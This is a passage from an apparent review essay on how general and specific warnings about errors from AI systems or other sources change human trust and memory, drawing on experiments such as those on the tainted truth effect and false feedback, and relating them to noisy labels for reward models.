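Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong, which also makes distrust look less harmful than it usually is. At the rates in the table, highlighting makes people 14 percentage points more likely to ignore helpful advice and 18 points less likely to follow bad advice, a small net benefit if the two kinds are equally common. If 80 of 100 pieces of advice were helpful, highlighting would cause about 11 more mistakes from ignoring good advice and prevent fewer than 4 from following bad advice.

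In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 participants sorted images into two categories, first alone and later with recommendations from a simulated AI. About a fifth of the recommendations were wrong. Some participants sorted geometric shapes by a rule they had to infer, and others tried to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. Everyone was told that the AI was good at the task but could make mistakes. Half also read that human intuition is a useful guide to such mistakes, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

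The researchers scored participants with d′, a standard measure of how well people tell two categories apart. Guessing scores 0. Participants averaged 0.95 on their own. Right advice raised the score by about 1.5 in the group without the extra instruction and 1.4 in the cautious group, a small but reliable difference. Wrong advice lowered it by 0.68 and 0.64, respectively, an inconclusive difference. Caution therefore reduced the benefit of good advice without clearly protecting people from bad advice.

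Peters and Scharlau conclude that the instruction made performance worse. That conclusion is a little strong, since the overall improvement was 0.89 without the instruction and 0.85 with it, and the margins of error overlap. The instruction hardly changed how often people accepted recommendations, which was 78% of the time without it and 77% with it.

More detailed information about uncertainty can even make people more trusting. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people judge a language model's answers to eight difficult medical questions. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word.

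Marking uncertain words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. The researchers estimated that agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the model was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong, so people trusted the model more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Marking the reasoning steps left agreement about the same, but people checked less. They followed links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. None of the displays made final answers significantly more accurate.

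The marks were not reliable evidence of error, so this result is weak evidence against localized information. Marks on single words showed how likely the model had been to choose each word, and a model can give a high probability to a word in a false sentence. Villavicencio and colleagues note that language models' uncertainty estimates are often too low. A reader who assumes unmarked words have been verified will then trust false sentences.

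Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed this kind of research and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial with medical students, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they used diagnostic advice. In a study of AI-generated misinformation, a general message about the source made people trust AI less but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. Descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study they helped people detect errors in three tasks.

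A warning can also be undeserved. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment in which people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with an explicit warning about bias. As in Gorman's experiments with false alarms, the warning alone caused the harm.

### True details from a suspect source

When eyewitnesses are warned that a source contains errors, they reject some accurate details because that source also reported them. Psychologists call this the tainted truth effect. Suppose you saw a blue car leave the scene of a robbery, and then read another witness's statement that mentions the blue car and a bearded driver, when in fact the driver had no beard. If the police warn you that the statement contains errors, you should become less sure about the beard, but you may also start to doubt the blue car.

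If you were sure of the car partly because someone else had mentioned it, a warning should make you somewhat less sure. But a report from a witness who is right more often than chance is still weak evidence that the detail is true. The warning has made you too skeptical if you accept a true detail less often than you would have if the witness had never mentioned it.

Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, looked for this effect in an experiment with 298 people. Participants watched four short videos of similar spying missions, and then another agent's account of the first mission. The account repeated some details correctly, mentioned others only vaguely and got others wrong. Some of the false details were new, and others came from one of the other three missions. Half of the participants then read that people's reports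 can contain mistakes and that they should rely on their own memory of the first mission. These are the results of a multiple-choice test, in percent:

| How the account treated the detail | What the figure counts | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated it correctly | Correct answers | 74.5 | 72.0 |
| Mentioned it vaguely | Correct answers | 58.5 | 64.5 |
| Replaced it with something new | False detail chosen | 24.5 | 15.5 |
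| Replaced it with a detail from another mission | False detail chosen | 17.0 | 15.5 |

The warning helped people reject new false details, but not those from another mission. Participants had seen the details from the other mission in a different video, so these could feel familiar. In two harder tests, where participants had to recall the details without a list of options, the warning did not significantly reduce false answers. It did not increase correct answers in any of the tests.

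The table shows slight evidence of a tainted truth effect. Without a warning, people did 16 points better on details the account had repeated correctly than on those it had mentioned vaguely. With a warning, the advantage was 7.5 points. The main analysis found no reliable effect, though a second statistical method found some support for one in the multiple-choice test. Warned people still did better on details the account had repeated correctly, so they had not begun to treat a claim by the other agent as evidence against that claim.

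Other memory research has found larger benefits from warnings. Smołka and Rubínová cite a meta-analysis by Blank and Launay, which found that warnings given after the misinformation reduce its influence. Warnings that reveal the real purpose of the experiment are especially effective. Participants then know that someone planted false details, whereas a warning that "reports can contain mistakes" leaves open whether the one they read does. Smołka and Rubínová suggest that their warning may have been too general, but their participants also had a harder task, because they had to keep four similar events apart.

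Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang tested a similar contrast in 2010 using news-like reports. People often keep relying on a claim after a report retracts it, even when they remember the retraction. A detailed warning about this tendency reduced it but did not eliminate it. A general reminder that the media do not always check facts before publishing helped less. Both groups also saw the retraction, so even telling people which claim was false did not fully undo what they had already learned.

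"Specific" therefore means different things in this research. Ecker and colleagues' detailed warning explained how people are misled, and the warnings that worked best in the meta-analysis made it certain that errors were present, but neither identified which items were false. Descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail narrow the search for errors, so they are the closest match to the localized information a developer might give a reward model.

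### Having something to check against

If general warnings fail because they don't identify the errors, marking every item as true or false should solve the problem. Metcalfe and Eich (2019), in *Memory and truth*, tested this with general-knowledge questions. Students typed an answer, rated their confidence and then saw a word in red that they had to remember. The red word was the right answer if theirs was wrong, and a plausible wrong answer if theirs was right. In the first experiment, nobody told them which words were true. In the second, a message marked each word as correct or incorrect. Later, both groups recalled the red words and then gave the true answers.

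Marking the words made little difference to which ones people remembered. Recall of true words was 58% without marks and 67% with them, and recall of false words was 68% without marks and 58% with them. Metcalfe and Eich argue that people could often tell true feedback from false on their own. In both experiments, the more confident students had been in a wrong answer, the better they remembered the correction. Students who had been right showed no such pattern when they received a false "correction", as though they had recognised it was false.

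But the marks raised the share of true answers on the final test from 54% to 76%. Among questions that students had first answered correctly, the share rose from 60% to 85%, so without marks the false feedback had led them to abandon many right answers. These figures come from separate experiments with 29 students each, so the comparison is less secure than one from a single randomised experiment.

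The marks were also unusually informative. Students knew that they would see a false word only when their own answer was right, so the mark "incorrect" confirmed their answer. A mark on a preference label would be just as informative to a reward model, because there are only two answers and if the label is wrong, the other answer is better.

In three further experiments, some students received false feedback after a wrong answer. When the false words were not marked, students remembered them about as well as true ones, recalling 62% of false words and 65% of true words in one experiment, and 54% and 53% in the other. Again, the more confident they had been in their mistake, the better they remembered the false replacement. On the final test, they gave the true answer only 2 to 3% of the time. In the last experiment, students learned which words were false and also saw the right answer. Those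 who had started with a wrong answer and received false feedback then gave the true answer 55% of the time, but the marks alone cannot explain this improvement.

People's own knowledge therefore protected them only where it was correct. A general warning depends on the same knowledge. It can help when the receiver has an independent way to check, such as a picture that shows the answer, but it can help much less when the receiver is already mistaken.

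Having a way to check is not enough if people don't use it. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, the samples were easy for people working without the AI, yet people who had the AI and a warning still copied its mistakes.
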